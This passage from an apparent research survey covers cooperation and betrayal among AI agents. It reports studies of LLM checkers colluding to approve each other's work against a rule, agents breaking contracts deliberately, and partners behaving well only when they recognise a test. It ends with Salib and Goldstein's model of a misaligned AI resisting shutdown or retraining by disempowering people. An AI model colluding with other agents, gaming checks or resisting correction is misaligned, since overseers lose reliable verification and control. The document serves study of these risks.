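Across ten models, both agents approved each other's work against the rule at least once in 94% of the sequences, and in 66% of all rounds. Some pairs openly agreed to do this in their messages, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in 90% of its attempts. In other pairs, as was usual with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent relaxed the rule first and its partner followed after seeing the reward. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often decided separately to ignore the rule and never discussed it.

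The researchers call this collusion, but the word makes it sound worse than it was at the start, since the rule was impossible to satisfy and approving good work is the right verdict. When the researchers instead rewarded Gemini 3.7 Flash for approving, its collusion fell from 72% to zero, so the reward alone doesn't explain its behavior. The danger is that anyone relying on the approvals can no longer tell which ones reflect a real check. Between 6% and 15% of the work was wrong, and a checker that approves work based on a short summary may let much of that through.

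Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how hard the habit is to break once it has formed. He saved the histories of 15 pairs for each of three models after both agents had approved each other's work against the rule twice. He then restarted each pair from that point with one thing changed. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents still approved:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
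|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stops, and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| A fine for each unverified approval, with the reason | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| The reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the reward started the collusion. The agents' memory then kept it going. Replacing one agent didn't stop the other from approving. The zeros in that row appear because the newcomers followed the rule and never approved, while the agents that stayed still approved in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts. In two of the models, working beside a newcomer made the old agent approve less often than before.

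When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to approve as well. Within five rounds, the agents were colluding again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five rounds, so an experienced partner couldn't make collusion more likely. Newcomers that ran on a different model often joined in too.

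The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length so that complete logs could get through, and planted faulty work for one agent to check. Agents that had been colluding then approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, while agents with no memory of colluding approved none. This suggests the colluding agents were still able and willing to check work once they received complete logs. Cahyono used only one kind of task and selected pairs that had started colluding fairly early, so the habit may be less persistent in general.

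Removing the culprit worked in the chess games because the harm came from one agent with a hidden aim. In these pairs, the harm came from an impossible rule and a reward for ignoring it, so a replacement tended to ignore the rule too. Someone who finds two agents approving each other's work without enforcing a rule should first check whether the agents could have followed it.

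## How the expectation of betrayal can cause conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by exploiting a partner that cooperates. But two agents can also fail to cooperate when neither wants to exploit the other, because each expects the other to defect. This can happen in the stag hunt, where hunting the stag counts as cooperating and chasing a hare counts as defecting. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In this game, the independent learners that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained usually settled for hares.

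With two players, the payoffs could be:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, defecting always earns 3, while cooperating earns 4 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate therefore does best by cooperating too. But if the chance that the partner will cooperate is below 75%, defecting earns more on average.

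Suppose there is a 10% chance that the partner is hostile and will certainly defect. If that were the only danger, cooperating would be worth 3.6 points and the agent should do it. But a friendly partner might defect too, because it is worried about the agent. If the chance of that is 20%, the total risk of defection is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Cooperating is now worth only 2.88 points, so the agent defects. A friendly partner that makes the same calculation also defects. Neither has betrayed the other, since neither relied on the other, but because both expected betrayal, each gets 3 points instead of 4. Almost two thirds of the risk came from partners that wanted to cooperate.

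### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The weak point in this calculation is the 20%, because it is unclear why a friendly partner would be worried enough to defect. The economist Thomas Schelling examined a similar question in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling pointed out that business partners face the same problem when they suspect each other of planning to run off with their joint assets.

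In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, its victim gets −0.5, and both get 0 if both attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20%, the other side expects 0.7 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking. Attacking is better only when the chance is above 50%.

Schelling asked whether a small risk of attack would grow as each side considered the other's fears. It doesn't if both sides know the risks and recognize that peace is best for both. If each side's initial chance of attacking is below 50%, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the risk stays the same. If either side's chance is above 50%, both are certain to attack.

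By the same reasoning, if both agents in the stag hunt know that the only danger is a 10% chance of hostility, a friendly partner has no reason to worry, because it too expects 3.6 points from cooperating. An agent that concludes only that its partner may be worried is making a mistake, which it could correct by considering what its partner has to worry about.

Schelling did find ways for fear to grow. One is nervousness. If frightened people are more likely to shoot, each has good reason to fear the other's fear. Another is an imperfect warning system. A side that expects an attack can decide to act on weaker evidence. It will then miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms, which makes it more dangerous to the other side. The other side responds by making its own system more sensitive.

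Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking on a false alarm, and adds half of what it estimates the other's chance of attacking to be. Both end up at 4%. If each adds 90% of its estimate, both end up at 20%, and if each adds all of it, the chance of an attack keeps rising.

The fear also depends on an advantage in moving first. Suppose one side in Schelling's example has a 60% chance of attacking without good reason. The other side expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from holding back, so it attacks. If it could not attack by surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and it would hold back, even though its opponent was just as dangerous.

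### The security dilemma

Preparing for betrayal can also look like preparing to betray. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem among states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough to do that could also threaten any country with a coast, colonies or sea trade.

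The dilemma gets worse when a state assumes that everyone knows it is peaceful, because it will then treat a rival's objections as evidence of guilt. In 1949, Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". An objection is evidence of hostility only if a hostile country is more likely to object than a peaceful one, and a peaceful country might well fear a powerful new alliance. Voicing suspicion can also make the dilemma worse. Jervis notes that when a hunter says he doubts the others, they have reason to expect him to defect, so they become more likely to defect themselves.

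Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. In 1914, the continental powers thought that whoever moved first would gain a decisive advantage. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. They might still have fought, since some governments may have wanted to expand, but they would have had less reason to hurry.

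The harm from misplaced trust matters just as much. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. If a lone cooperator in the stag hunt got 2 points instead of 0, cooperating would be worthwhile as long as the partner was at least 50% likely to cooperate. A 28% risk of defection would then no longer be a reason to defect.

### How a few hostile players can make everyone arm

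Fear can spread even without nervousness or false alarms. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not its rival's. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets a small benefit minus its cost, and the other suffers a large loss.

Say that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, the benefit is 0.4 and the loss is 10. Countries with a cost below 0.4 build no matter what they expect. These are the hostile ones, and they make up 5% of the total. All the others would rather that neither side built. But if a country thinks its rival will build with probability p, it does better to build whenever

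c < 0.4(1 − p) + 10p.

When p is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.88, so the 11% of countries with a cost below 0.88 build. A country that works this out must raise p from 5% to 11%, which raises the right-hand side to 1.46 and the share that builds to 18%. Repeating this step raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. An arms race is therefore certain, even though neither country is hostile in about 90% of pairs.

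The number of hostile countries matters less than how the others' costs are distributed. If the other 95% all had costs above 4, no country's cost would fall between 0.4 and 0.88, and a country that expected only the hostile ones to build would have no reason to build too. In Baliga and Sjöström's general rule, F(c) is the share of countries with a cost of c or less, and d is the loss from being the only one unarmed. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, every country builds as long as some are hostile, however few.

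This better explains the 20% in the stag hunt. Suppose one in five friendly partners values a hare at 3.7 points instead of 3. With a 10% chance of hostility, cooperating is worth 3.6 points, so these partners sensibly defect. That raises the risk of defection to 28% for everyone else, so friendly agents for whom a hare is worth 3 defect as well, and cooperation fails even though nobody has made a mistake.

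### When talk helps

Could the two countries avoid this by talking first? Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even a hostile one has a reason to claim that it is peaceful. Nobody enforces what they say. Even so, Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the messages are informative. For the costs in the example, their equations give these groups:

| Group | Share of countries | Message | Builds weapons |
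|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 1.52) | 19% | "Dove" | Always |
| Fairly tough (1.52 to 2.87) | 17% | "Hawk" | Unless the rival also says "hawk" |
| Normal (above 2.87) | 64% | "Dove" | Only if the rival says "hawk" |

Each group has a reason to send its message:

- A very tough country wants an unarmed rival. If it says "dove", the 64% of rivals that are normal stay unarmed. If it said "hawk", only the 17% that are fairly tough would.
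- A normal country says "dove" because saying "hawk" would start more arms races.
- A fairly tough country cares most about matching its rival. By saying "hawk" it gets into more arms races, but once it has heard the reply, it knows exactly what its rival will do.

When two countries both say "dove", each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. Fear spreads to normal countries through the fairly tough ones, so ruling those out lets normal countries risk staying unarmed. With talk, neither country builds in 44% of pairs and both build in 32%, whereas both build in every pair without talk. If the benefit of building alone were 0.08, only 1% of countries would be hostile, and both would build in 13% of pairs. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as hostile types become rarer.

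In the remaining 24% of pairs in the original example, a very tough country says "dove" and then arms against a normal one that stayed unarmed. Talk has replaced some needless conflict with betrayal. Baliga and Sjöström show that such betrayal is unavoidable, because a hostile country would never reveal itself. They compare it to Hitler signing a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Every type of country is still better off on average than without talk.

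Talk doesn't always work, because the countries can ignore each other's messages, and then the arms race remains certain. If attacking first brings a large advantage, each side may want to attack even when it is sure the other won't, so reassurance doesn't help. Talk also can't fix a faulty warning system, because that danger doesn't come from doubt about what the other side wants.

### Does better prediction make conflict more likely?

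In this model, better knowledge of what others want makes conflict less likely. If both countries' costs became public, they could stay unarmed whenever neither was hostile, which is true of about 90% of pairs. Even making only one country's cost public would help. If that cost were above 0.88, as it is for 89% of countries, the country could safely stay unarmed. A rival that wasn't hostile would know this and have no reason to build, so about 85% of pairs could avoid building.

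The knowledge has to be shared, though. Suppose that in the stag hunt the agent privately learns that its partner is friendly, but has no way to show that it is friendly too. If there is a 20% chance that the partner defects out of worry, cooperating is now worth 3.2 points and the agent cooperates. But if that chance is 30%, cooperating is worth only 2.8 points, and the agent defects even though it knows its partner is friendly.

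In the arms race example, deeper reasoning is more dangerous than better information. If every country stopped after three rounds of "others will build because they expect others to build", only 27% would build, but if every country followed the argument to its end, all of them would. Each country would also be correct in expecting its rival to build. An agent's accurate forecasts therefore don't prove that its suspicion was justified, because the suspicion may have caused the defections. An evaluator could check this by convincing the partner that the agent will cooperate and then running it again, since a friendly partner would cooperate and a hostile one would still defect.

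Deeper reasoning doesn't always lead to conflict. When the players know each other's risks and payoffs, as in Schelling's first model, they can think further and see that their fears are groundless. Deeper reasoning spreads fear when some players are privately a little more wary than others, players lose a lot by trusting the wrong partner, and peaceful players can't prove that they are peaceful. If lone cooperators got 2 points, for example, even the partners that value a hare at 3.7 points would cooperate, because they would expect 3.8 points from cooperating, and the fear would never start.

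A detector may catch more betrayals because it is more sensitive rather than more accurate. Schelling notes that even a real technical improvement in warning systems can leave both sides with more false alarms. This could happen if each side used the improvement to catch more attacks and ignored the danger its false alarms posed to the other.

These results are about idealized players, and it isn't clear how far they apply to AI agents. Payne's crisis simulation suggests that expecting an attack can cause one, but the evidence comes from only a single game.

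The models also assume that most players want peace. Jervis warns of the opposite mistake, trusting a hostile state. He argues that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler's grievances as limited partly because they blamed the First World War on needless fear. If more than a quarter of partners in the stag hunt are hostile, a friendly agent that can't tell which ones are hostile should defect, even if it is sure that every friendly partner will cooperate.

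## Arrangements that let wary agents cooperate

In the stag hunt, a friendly agent that expects betrayal chases a hare, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The agent can often do better by changing the terms before the hunt starts. Suppose each hunter leaves 3 points with a neighbour they both trust, and a hunter who deserts the other forfeits them to the one who stayed. An agent whose partner deserts now gets 3 points, as much as a hare is worth, so it can hunt the stag however suspicious it is. The deposit turns each hunter's promise into a commitment, which is a promise that carries a penalty for breaking it or is impossible to break. Anticipating betrayal helps here, because an agent that can work out what its partner would gain by deserting knows how large the deposit has to be.

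### Good intentions aren't enough

Even agents with nearly the same goals can need such arrangements. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example known as the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people want it to be as good as possible. Each agent gets 1 point for every level of the service's quality, plus a bonus of 4 points if it chose a lower quality than the other agent, or 2 if they chose the same.

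If both agents choose 7, each gets 9 points. But if one drops to 6 while the other stays at 7, it gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent now gets 6, and can raise that to 9 by dropping to 5. Each agent can keep gaining by undercutting the other until both choose 0, get 2 points each and provide a worthless service. This is the only equilibrium, even though both agents care mostly about quality. Predicting the other's choice doesn't help, since the best reply to any choice above 0 is to go one lower.

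Closer alignment doesn't solve the problem either. An agent gains by undercutting whenever the bonus is worth more than two steps of quality, so on a scale from 0 to 700 the same 4-point bonus, less than 1% of the range, would still lead both agents to choose 0. A modest commitment would solve it. An agent gains at most 1 point by undercutting a partner that chose 7, so a fine slightly above 1 point for choosing anything lower would keep both at 7 once they were there.

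### Signing, breaking and punishing in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, tested what happens to agreements when nobody outside the game enforces them. They started with programs that had learned Diplomacy from human games and then from reinforcement learning, but couldn't communicate. They added two ways of making agreements about the next turn:

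- In a peace pact, two players promise not to attack each other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so.
- In a joint plan, two players fix every move that each of them will make. Each player first proposes a plan to every other player, then picks one plan that involves it, and a plan takes effect only if both partners pick it.

A program looked for good deals by simulating the next turn under various agreements and searching for one that left both sides better off than no deal. Kramár and colleagues then built agents that treated their agreements differently. A *negotiator* always kept them. A *breaker* signed, then assumed its partner would comply and made whichever move was best for itself. A *sanctioner* kept its own agreements, but if a player broke one with it, it chose moves for the rest of the game to maximize its own chance of winning minus that player's.

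Suppose a sanctioner can choose between a move that gives it a 20% chance of winning and the breaker 25%, and one that gives it 18% and the breaker 10%. Subtracting the breaker's chance from the sanctioner's gives the first move a score of −5 and the second +8. The sanctioner therefore picks the second, giving up two percentage points of its own chance of winning to punish the breaker.

The last agent, the *learned deviator*, behaved like a negotiator until it could gain enough by breaking an agreement and the other players were too weak to retaliate strongly. Kramár and colleagues chose the two thresholds that let it win most often against six sanctioners.

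| Agents | Opponents | How often the agents won, compared with their opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | Silent programs | Up to 1.56 times as often with peace pacts, 2.49 times with joint plans |
| Breakers | Negotiators | Two to three times as often |
| Breakers | A majority of sanctioners | Much less often |
| Learned deviator | Six sanctioners | 1.7% more often with peace pacts, 1.0% with joint plans |

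A milder defence, refusing all further agreements with a breaker, also cut the breakers' advantage, but punishing them worked better. Against sanctioners, the learned deviator kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. Its remaining advantage was 1.7% more wins, which is only about a quarter of a percentage point for a player with a one-in-seven chance of winning. Much as in opponent shaping, the sanctioners' behaviour made keeping agreements the better strategy for a learning partner.

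With peace pacts, the few remaining betrayals came late, on turn 82 on average in games that lasted 101 turns. The deviator won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but the betrayals may not have caused those wins, because it waited until it was strong and its opponents were weak.

Sanctioning puts the sanctioner at some disadvantage, so each player would prefer to leave it to the others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioners was close to an equilibrium but not quite at one, and that learning agents might gradually stop punishing.

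Later work has moved from fixed protocols to ordinary language. Cicero, a program built by Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022), negotiated with people in natural language and reached human-level play. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reassessed it in two dozen games with people and found that it consistently outplayed them. But a player with strong tactics can win without cooperating much, so we can't infer from Cicero's victories whether people could rely on its promises. In newer tests, language models write contracts that last for weeks, and one side can't always tell whether the other failed through bad luck.

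### Splitting an exchange into small steps

Suppose a buyer wants ten batches of labelled data. Each batch costs the seller 6 points to produce and is worth 14 to the buyer, and they agree on a price of 10. If the buyer pays all 100 points in advance, the seller can deliver nothing and save 60 points in production costs. If the buyer instead pays for one batch at a time and stops after the first missing delivery, the seller can save only 6 points by cheating and loses the 4-point profit on every later batch.

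A seller that cares only about this trade will take the money for the last batch and not deliver, since it has no later profit to lose. By backward induction, cooperation then fails on every earlier batch too, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

Small steps therefore need some outside penalty, but it can be small. If the seller would lose 7 points of other business by cheating, it delivers every batch, because cheating would save it only 6. If the buyer had paid everything at once, the penalty would have had to exceed 60 to keep the seller honest.

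Splitting a trade into smaller steps isn't always better. If processing each payment uses up half a point, ten steps use up 5 of the 80 points the trade creates, and a hundred steps would use up 50. Some exchanges can't be divided at all, such as the sale of a secret that is worthless until the buyer has all of it.

A test in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) shows the last-step problem. A customer and a caterer alternated payments and deliveries for 11 weeks under a contract that nobody enforced. Each language model played against a program that kept the contract until the model broke it. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. As the supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it in 42% of games and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. In one game, Claude delivered on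 schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

The small steps limited the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's customers averaged 366 points, against 344 for a program that kept the contract as long as the supplier did, so their breaches gained them only about 6%. The models broke easy contracts about as readily as hard ones, so difficulty wasn't the main cause of the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, a language model classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'.

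The models were told simply to maximize their own score, and withholding a final payment does that when the game is about to end. When Sajja and Zimmermann told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%. The models' scores also fell, but those scores covered only one contract, so they left out anything an honest agent might earn from later ones.

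The models also responded quickly to broken agreements. When a partner never kept its side, they stopped keeping theirs in at least 89% of the relevant games. They did this without being told to, whereas Kramár and colleagues had to program their agents to respond to broken agreements. Some models were slow, however. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, lost about 20 points before it gave up on a customer that never paid.

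### Reputation and its abuse

A buyer that will never deal with a seller again can still punish the seller by warning others. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and each agent expects to need help once. If everyone helps only agents with a good reputation, an agent gains on average by helping if doing so raises its chance of a good reputation by more than one third.

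Errors in reports weaken this incentive. If reports about an agent are right 90% of the time, helping raises its chance of a good name from 10% to 90%, which is worth 2.4 points. If they are right only 60% of the time, the chance rises from 40% to 60%, which is worth 0.6 points, less than the agent gives up by helping. Agents have a reason to help only if reports are right more than two thirds of the time. People may trust unreliable reports too readily. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment in which participants acted on gossip even when it was unreliable, so a liar could presumably have damaged an honest player's name.

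Refusals are also hard to judge. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat is doing what the system needs, but an observer who doesn't know about the cheat will judge it selfish. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also describes work by Hilbe and colleagues, who found that well-known rules for judging others can stop being stable once observers have different information. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a betrayal spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one.

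Software agents can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so the agents may not have the stable reputations that long-term reciprocity requires. If new identities are free, others have to treat every newcomer as a possible cheat returning under another name, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A registration fee or deposit would help if it exceeded the gain from one betrayal.

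Language models have used reputations badly in some tests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. In one arrangement, each model met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in the previous three rounds. The models defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had just defected, which is a reasonable way to punish. But they did not reward cooperation, since they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

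In two of the dilemmas, every model except the Gemini models also defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before any player had a record, so many players started with a bad reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players could be enough to spoil such a system for everyone. Giving the models more history, including what their partners' earlier partners had done, made matters slightly worse, although in theory it should help them tell a justified refusal to cooperate from a selfish one.

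Gossip may sustain cooperation better than raw records of past moves. *The Reciprocity Gradient* reports that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that gossip in ordinary language could sustain cooperation among self-interested language-model agents when each read the others' messages before acting. A message can explain why an agent refused to help, while a list of moves can't. But this advantage depends on agents having little reason to lie about one another.

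### Checking before paying

An agent that doubts its partner can withhold payment until it has checked the work, and it doesn't need to check every job. Suppose a writer pays a tester 10 points per job, and running the full tests costs the tester 4, so an honest tester earns 6. If the writer inspects the logs of a randomly chosen share p of jobs and refuses to pay when the tests are missing, a tester that skips the tests earns 10(1 − p) on average. The tester therefore earns at least as much by running the tests if the writer checks at least 40% of jobs. If the tester also has to put down a deposit of 10 points and forfeits it when caught, checking 20% is enough.

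Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a more elaborate version for disarmament. Two sides take turns giving up some of their options, and neither takes its next step until it has verified the other's last one. They have to order the steps so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Such an order doesn't always exist, and finding out whether it does is computationally hard in general. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that software could do something similar by taking turns adding lines of code that rule out certain actions.

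An agent can also test a software partner by running a copy of it. Suppose an investor can give a partner $10, which triples to $30, and the partner then decides how much to give back. A selfish partner would return nothing, so the investor shouldn't invest. But suppose the investor can first give a simulated $30 to a copy of the partner, and invest only if the copy returns, say, $15. A partner that can't tell whether it is the copy has to act the same way in both cases. Even a selfish partner would then return $15 and keep the other $15, because if it kept everything, the investor wouldn't invest and it would get nothing.

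All of these checks can fail:

- A partner that recognizes the simulation can behave well there and cheat in earnest. One of the whistleblowers in the Google DeepMind case study guessed that it was in a test, so this isn't far-fetched.
- The check itself may have a flaw, like the grader in the same study that accepted fraudulent proofs.
- Checking first also lets the buyer cheat. Once it has read a proof or a piece of code, it may have everything it wanted and refuse to pay.

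The last problem is a reason to bring in somebody else, who can hold the payment and release it when the work passes inspection.

### Enforcement by a third party

A third party can make a contract binding by moving points between the players. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 3 points. The defector is left with 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 3 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 2 or 1, so neither player needs to predict the other.

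Players may let a mediator decide for them. They know in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for any player that delegates alone. A player that delegates gets 3 points if its partner also delegates, and otherwise does as well as it would have by defecting, so delegating is safe even for an agent that expects its partner to defect.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. To choose a contract or mediator, each model proposed one, the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect. The table's scores run from 0 (everybody defected) to 1 (everybody cooperated). The last column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, which couldn't be run for reputation.

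| Arrangement | Average score | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation from partners' own moves | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation with additional history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement, all the newer models defected nearly all the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models became free-riders in games where players contribute to a common pot, but in *CoopEval* two newer models that answered without extended reasoning also defected. The arrangements increased cooperation without making the models less selfish. When the models explained a decision to cooperate, they mostly wrote that it served their own interests.

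The comparison somewhat favours contracts and mediators because the experimenters guaranteed that both would work, whereas under repetition and reputation the models had to do the punishing themselves. When Sajja and Zimmermann tested contracts without enforcement, the written terms did little to stop breaches, so enforcement probably matters more than the contract.

How the third party enforces a contract matters too. In Wyse and colleagues' game, two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move costs a chip of the square's colour, and since one player starts with red chips and the other with blue, they often need each other's help. A player can promise to pay for some of its partner's moves, but without a contract nothing enforces the promise. The models failed to make 32% of the promised payments, and the failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for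 Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were probably not betrayals, since a player could also run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts before the game. In one version, a program transferred the promised chips automatically. In another, a language model acted as a judge, rereading the negotiation at every turn to decide whether it covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in:

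- 61% of games without a contract;
- 79% with automatic transfers;
- 46% with the judge.

Both kinds of contract usually covered too few squares, so the players still had to trade during the game. The judge wasn't the main problem, since the number of squares covered was about the same with either kind. The players proposed fewer than half as many trades under the judged contracts, often on the grounds that the contract already covered them. An agreement can evidently make agents less careful about what it leaves out. These results come from older models, most of which played each board only once.

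Enforcement also requires a third party that can see a breach and has the power to act on it, which the DeepMind whistleblowers lacked. The agents must also trust the third party, because a dishonest enforcer could do more harm than a dishonest partner. This is especially difficult for promises that people make to AI systems.

Finally, the agents have to be able to keep the contract. Sajja and Zimmermann's models almost never included terms for bad luck, such as spoiled ingredients, unless told to. Strictly enforcing a contract without those terms would punish honest suppliers for accidents, and a cunning customer might insist on impossible terms to collect the penalty. Averaged over all conditions, about 15% of the models' contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal.

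### Reading the partner's program

If two agents can read each other's code, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's code. The simplest program of this kind cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When two people each submit this program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other person's program would then defect. But the program would also defect against a copy of itself that had one extra space.

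A more forgiving program, by Oesterheld, cooperates 1% of the time without looking at its opponent. The other 99% of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one layer cooperates without simulating further. This takes 100 layers on average. Each layer above then copies that cooperation, so the two programs always cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program averages 0.99 points against an opponent that always defects, compared with 1 if it always defected too. The defector averages 1.04 but could have had 3 by cooperating.

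Inspecting a partner's code works for short programs, but today's AI agents are much harder to read. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters and on its prompt, and nobody can yet predict with certainty from these what it will do. An agent also has to know that the code it inspected is the code its partner will run. If it shows its own code in return, a hostile partner can search that code for weaknesses.

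### Relying on similarity

An agent may not need to read its partner's code if it knows the two are alike. Suppose it believes there is a probability s that its partner will make the same choice it does. If it takes its own choice as evidence of the partner's, cooperating is worth 3s on average and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better if s is above five sevenths, or about 71%.

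Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the agent most reason to expect a good outcome, so it favours cooperating with a close copy. Causal decision theory considers only the act's effects. Since the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, this theory recommends defecting however similar they are. The disagreement rarely matters for people, who have no exact copies, but it can matter for AI systems because developers routinely copy software.

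Similarity alone doesn't produce cooperation in practice. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of Gemma copies, and every pair ended in mutual defection. Copies can also have different instructions. In the chess experiment, the saboteur ran on the same model as the teammates it was deceiving, so trusting it because it was a copy would have been a serious mistake.

### A betrayer that expects the safeguard

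Some of these arrangements work because the partner can anticipate them, so a cleverer agent won't necessarily get round them. A deposit or a threat of punishment prevents betrayal only if the partner knows about it and can work out that betrayal would leave it worse off. A better forecaster is easier to deter in this way, as long as the penalty is large enough and certain enough.

The learned deviator is a fair test of this because Kramár and colleagues tuned it to beat sanctioners. Its best strategy was to be honest nearly all the time, and it gained almost nothing from its rare deviations. But it had only two thresholds to adjust, so a more flexible deviator might have done better.

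Other safeguards do depend on the partner not knowing something. The writer can safely announce that it checks 40% of jobs, just as Kuhn's second player could announce how often it bluffs. But if the tester learns which jobs the writer will check, it can skip the tests on all the others. A simulated trial is also useless once the partner can recognize it. An agent should therefore choose its checks at random and make trials as much like real work as it can.

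A penalty can't deter a partner that would gain more from one betrayal than it can be made to lose. If a tester can deposit at most 10 points and a rival would pay it 1,000 to let a fault through, neither the deposit nor the fee will keep it honest. The writer can then divide the testing among several testers that don't know one another, so that bribing one is no longer enough to get the fault through, or run the most important tests itself.

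## Trust between people and AI systems

When two software agents distrust each other, their owners can demand deposits, inspect logs or appoint a judge. An AI system that distrusts its developer has far fewer options. The developer owns it, chooses what it learns, controls what it sees and can delete it, and no court would hear its complaint. People also have reason to distrust AI systems, because a system with goals they don't share might cooperate only until it has a better alternative.

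For now, trust between people and AI systems is mostly a problem for people, who can switch off a system that misbehaves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) discusses later systems that can plan roughly as well as people and are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals people don't want. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control, but couldn't be sure of winning a fight with people.

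### A prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes

Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that an AI system is legally its developer's property. A system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 80% is worth more to the developer than one whose goals overlap by 40%, so the developer has good reason to switch off or retrain the second. Either would stop that system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the developer, so the system also has a reason to disempower people in general. A shutdown therefore benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk of retaliation.

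They give the two sides these payoffs, with the AI system's first:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

People can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI can attack by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are those of the usual prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Tit for tat doesn't help, because a side that loses can't retaliate in the next round.

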